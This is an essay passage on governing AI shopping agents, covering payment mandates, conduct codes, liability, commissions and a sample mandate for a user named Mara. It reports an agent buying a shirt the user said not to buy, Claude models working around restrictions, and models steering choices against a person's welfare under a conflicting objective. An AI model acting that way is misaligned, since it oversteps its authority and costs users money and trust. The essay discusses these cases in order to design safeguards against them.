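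An agent that follows this rule will gradually get less new evidence of Mara's tastes, because she chooses less for herself as it takes over more of the shopping. After a year it might be relying on tastes she no longer has. Every couple of months, it could start with an empty basket and let her fill it without suggestions. This would be a small chore for her, but the agent would probably learn more from it than from all the orders it placed in between.

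### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol builds some of these rules into payment systems. Its website, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, raises three questions about a purchase by an agent: whether the user gave the agent specific authority, whether the agent's request reflects what the user intends, and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers authority thoroughly. A user who is present sees the finished basket and signs for it. A user who will be absent first signs a set of constraints called an open mandate. The agent then fills a basket within those constraints and signs it with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies check the basket against each constraint that concerns them. They must use ordinary deterministic code for these checks, because the specification treats a shopping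 agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. The screen where the user signs can't depend on a language model either.

The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also requires the agent to show each company only the constraints that company needs. After presenting one open mandate, the agent may not present another unless it receives a rejection. This stops it from approving several baskets under one permission, so a standing permission for weekly groceries seems to need a new mandate every week.

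The protocol can't show that the agent understood the user. The agent works out what the user wants and then drafts the constraints, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats how it does this as out of scope. Suppose Mara asks for "the usual" and the agent writes "snacks, up to $10". If she signs, everyone else in the transaction can verify that a bag of crisps is a snack under $10, but not that she meant crisps. Wagman adds that a signature can't prove that the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover how one shopping agent would pass a mandate to another or how companies should settle disputes, although its signed receipts can serve as evidence.

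A restriction can also fail because only the agent's company receives it. The Conversation's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an access token, a kind of digital key, that the user approved weeks earlier and that still works at the checkout. The retailer has a valid order and the payment service has a valid charge, but only the agent's company has the instruction not to buy.

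The article proposes that the agent's company turn the request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and have the user approve them before the agent starts. Each later action would need a check against those limits and a record that nobody could alter unnoticed. This would catch the shirt purchase, because software can easily check "no purchase". It would help less with "something nice for Sunday", which is harder to check.

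American law may soon require some of these records. The Conversation reports that Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the national standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the different companies in a purchase, which are the records the shirt buyer lacks.

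### Conduct rules for the model

AI developers also write rules for their models' behavior. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that under the draft a model would have to work strictly within the bounds its operator requests and could not expand its goals. Any subagent it used would have safety limits at least as strict as the model's own and would have to obey an order to shut down.

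Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that can finish a task only by breaking a rule should therefore leave the task unfinished. If the only apples left are at a shop Mara hasn't approved, the agent shouldn't buy them. This is the right priority for a shopping agent, since going without apples matters less than having limits she can rely on.

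Nobody can say yet how well the code works. According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), Microsoft isn't training models on it yet and plans to publish a revision towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The bounds also come from the operator, the business that deploys the model. If the operator is a supermarket, a model could stay within the bounds and still serve the supermarket better than it serves Mara.

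Writing a limit into an agent's rules doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions. The $40 limit therefore belongs in the payment company's software, where the model can't change it. Conduct rules are still worth having, because no payment check can cover everything an agent might do.

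### Where the rules conflict

Some of the nine rules make others harder to follow. An agent that may not act unasked when choices conflict has to ask questions, and a user who gets too many questions starts approving carelessly. Suppose an agent asks about 20 purchases a week, one of them a $30 mistake, and the user reads five of the questions and approves the rest unread. If the questions come in random order, she has a one-in-four chance of catching the mistake. If the agent asks only about the five most expensive purchases, and the mistake is among them, she will catch it.

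The agent could then leave out the other 15, or ask once for a rule that covers them all. Mara would have to answer "Which crisps tonight?" every night, but she would have to answer "Should I ever order crisps unless you ask me to?" only once. The designer should count questions as part of the agent's performance and have the auditor check how many errors people catch as the number of questions goes up.

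Recording the setting of each choice reduces Mara's privacy. The time of an order and what was on the screen help the agent interpret her orders of crisps, but the same log would show anyone who obtained it when she goes to bed and which weeks she is away. Recording "late evening" instead of "11:04 p.m." would reveal less and be nearly as useful to the agent. She could also keep the log on her own phone and decide which 50 orders an auditor may see, but the auditor would then have to trust that she or her agent hadn't picked only orders that made the agent look good. Letting the auditor choose the order numbers at random before seeing the contents would prevent such selection.

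Limits raise a more awkward privacy problem. If "no unasked crisps after ten" stays inside Mara's agent, the supermarket can't enforce it, just as the retailer couldn't enforce the instruction about the shirt. If the agent shares the rule, a company that sells crisps learns when she is likely to give in. Her permission for unasked orders could instead expire at ten every night, so the supermarket could check the time without learning the reason. The only drawback is that her agent couldn't buy other things late at night, such as milk, unless she asked.

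Limiting how many votes a delegate can accept overrides some people's choice of delegate. If 30 members of Ana's co-op give Chloe their votes on the roof and the co-op lets her accept only ten, 20 people don't get the representative they wanted. But if those 20 cast their own votes, the co-op's chance of being right rises from 80% to 95%. The limit seems reasonable for a question with a right answer, as long as the co-op announces it beforehand and lets people name a second choice. In the playground vote, the limit can't improve accuracy, so it is much harder to justify telling Ana that her delegate can't accept her vote.

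Limiting how many people may use one shopping agent would be worse still, because it would take a good agent away from people to protect them from its occasional mistakes. The company can instead limit how fast a mistake spreads by releasing each new version to a few customers first. Suppose its agent shops for twelve million people, and a new version of the model sends unwanted crisps to 5% of them. If everyone gets the new version at once, the agent places 600,000 wrong orders in the first week. If 1% of customers get it first, the agent places 6,000, and the company has time to notice the mistake before it reaches everyone else.

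### Who pays for a wrong order

Wagman names five parties that could bear the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but buys the wrong thing: the user, if the instruction was unclear; the agent's provider, if its model misunderstood a clear instruction; a merchant whose own agent negotiated worse terms; the platform that decided which options came first; and the payment company. There is currently no rule for which of them should bear it.

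Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears a loss, for example by placing it on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Similarly, when the card industry introduced chips, it made parties that hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. Companies can also insure against a loss once they know they would bear it.

On this principle, a shop that accepts an order outside Mara's signed limits should pay, because it could have checked them. If the order is inside the limits but the agent misread her preferences, the provider should usually pay, because it can test and correct the model and she can't. It is harder to decide who should pay when the mandate is badly worded. Mara could have been clearer, but the provider's software probably drafted what she signed, and the provider can learn from thousands of other customers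 which wordings go wrong. That is a reason to make the provider pay in at least the common cases.

Making the provider pay would give it a reason to ask Mara about everything, so that it could later cite her approval. An approval should therefore protect the provider only if the prompt showed her what was wrong with the order. Some customers would also eat the crisps and then ask for a refund, but shops that deliver groceries already have to deal with this.

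The bigger problem is that hardly anyone complains about losing $3. If an agent places a million wrong orders that cost $3 each and one customer in twenty asks for a refund, the provider pays $150,000 for $3 million of harm. One-tap refunds would help. A regulator could also use the random sample of past orders to estimate the unreported harm and base penalties on that estimate.

Wagman doubts that the industry will fix this alone, since AI labs, payment companies and shopping platforms are writing the standards and each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. That seems right. The same companies have good reasons to agree on signatures and receipts, which is probably why AP2 covers those in detail and leaves disputes for later.

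### When the agent's company earns from the shop

OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet at launch, but Wagman points out that business models change. An agent whose company earns fees, sells placement or carries advertising has a conflict of interest that the user can't see.

Suppose one of two supermarkets pays the agent's company a 5% commission. If a customer spends $40 a week there, the company earns $104 a year, or about $1.2 billion from twelve million such customers. If the other supermarket would have sold Mara the same basket for $1 less a week, she loses $52 a year and may never find out. A company that adjusted its agent to bring in more revenue could cause this without anyone intending to cheat her.

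Financial regulators faced a similar conflict of interest with brokers and advisers, and responded with duties to disclose it and to act in the client's best interest. Wagman wants enforceable standards of this kind for consumer agents, along with independent checks. The case for a duty of loyalty is strong because Mara uses the agent so that she doesn't have to compare shops herself. A company could reply that commissions keep its agent free to use, and that a shop that pays them may still be the best one. Both may be true, and a duty of loyalty could allow commissions while requiring the agent to make the choice it would have made without them.

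Disclosure can't establish that the agent is loyal, because Mara can't tell from "we may earn a commission" whether the commission affected the agent's choice. An auditor can find out by giving the agent the same mandate many times, attaching the commission first to one supermarket and then to the other. The agent isn't loyal if its choices follow the commission.

The auditor would have to repeat the test for every model. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had five AI models choose how much a person should work, in 4,500 runs. Each option showed the hours, the income after tax, the fatigue and a score. Models told to serve the person faithfully always chose the option with the highest score. When the researchers gave them a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly chose that option, while GLM mostly moved to lower incomes, a small GPT model mostly to higher ones, and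 Qwen in both directions. An auditor can therefore learn little about one model by testing another, and an average over all of them could hide large errors in opposite directions.

The faithful runs are also less reassuring than they look, because the models could read the scores. Their rankings matched the scores much less when they had only the scoring formula, and hardly at all when they had only the underlying facts. Mara's groceries don't come with scores, so an agent could be entirely loyal to her and still misjudge what she would want. The commission test therefore can't replace asking her.

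Purchase data alone wouldn't expose a disloyal agent either. Zhang and colleagues construct pairs of cases in which a government sees the same incomes and responses to taxes, but the agents' choices affect people's welfare differently. A regulator looking only at grocery sales would have the same problem, so auditors need access to the agent itself.

### Mara's mandate

Mara's agent drafts a mandate from six months of her orders, and she edits it. The draft allows the agent to buy two bags of crisps a week, but she decides she would rather order those herself.

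1. Buy groceries only from the two shops Mara has chosen, for at most $40 a week including delivery. This permission ends on March 31, 2027.
2. Every Sunday, buy fruit for up to $15 without asking, as long as she can cancel for free until the shop packs it.
3. Buy crisps only when she asks, at whatever hour. Don't suggest them.
4. Ask before buying anything else. State the price, whether she can return it and what it leaves of the week's $40. No reply means no.
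5. Send no questions between ten at night and eight in the morning.
6. Give the courier's agent an address and a delivery time, but no money and no order history. Use no other agents.
7. Ignore commissions when choosing, and show her any that the provider would earn.
8. Record who chose each item and the part of the day. Don't learn her tastes from the agent's own choices.
9. Twice a month, ask about one past order, drawn at random.
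10. Stop everything, including the courier, when she presses the stop button. The provider refunds any order that breaks these rules.

On Sunday morning the agent orders apples and bananas for $11. The second rule permits the order, so the agent uses Mara's log only to decide which fruit to buy. The shop checks the total and the date against the signed limits, and the fruit is logged as the agent's choice. A few weeks later, one of the random questions is about this order, and Mara says she throws half the fruit away every Friday, which her orders couldn't show. The agent proposes buying half as much, and she agrees.

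Going by the log, there is a 90% chance that Mara would order crisps at eleven on Tuesday night. If the agent mistook that for the chance that she endorses the order, it would buy a $3 bag, because the rule for acting or asking requires only 83%. The mandate forbids the agent to buy crisps unprompted or wake her with a question, so it does nothing. If Mara asks for crisps, the agent buys them without comment and records that she chose them late in the evening. It can behave properly without knowing whether they are a lapse or a treat.

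On Wednesday the agent notices that she has saved a paella recipe, and one of her shops sells a jar of saffron for $32. Saffron is a grocery, the shop is on her list and the price is under $40, so a spending limit alone would let the order through. Under the fourth rule, the agent has to ask her first. At lunchtime it tells her that the jar costs $32, that she can't return it and that the provider would earn a 5% commission. It also tells her that she would have only $8 left for the week, which isn't enough for Sunday's usual fruit, and that a small packet costs $6.

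She buys the packet of saffron. The agent shouldn't conclude that she likes saffron, because it suggested the purchase and offered her only two sizes. If she hadn't replied, the agent would have bought nothing, and she could have made the paella without saffron.
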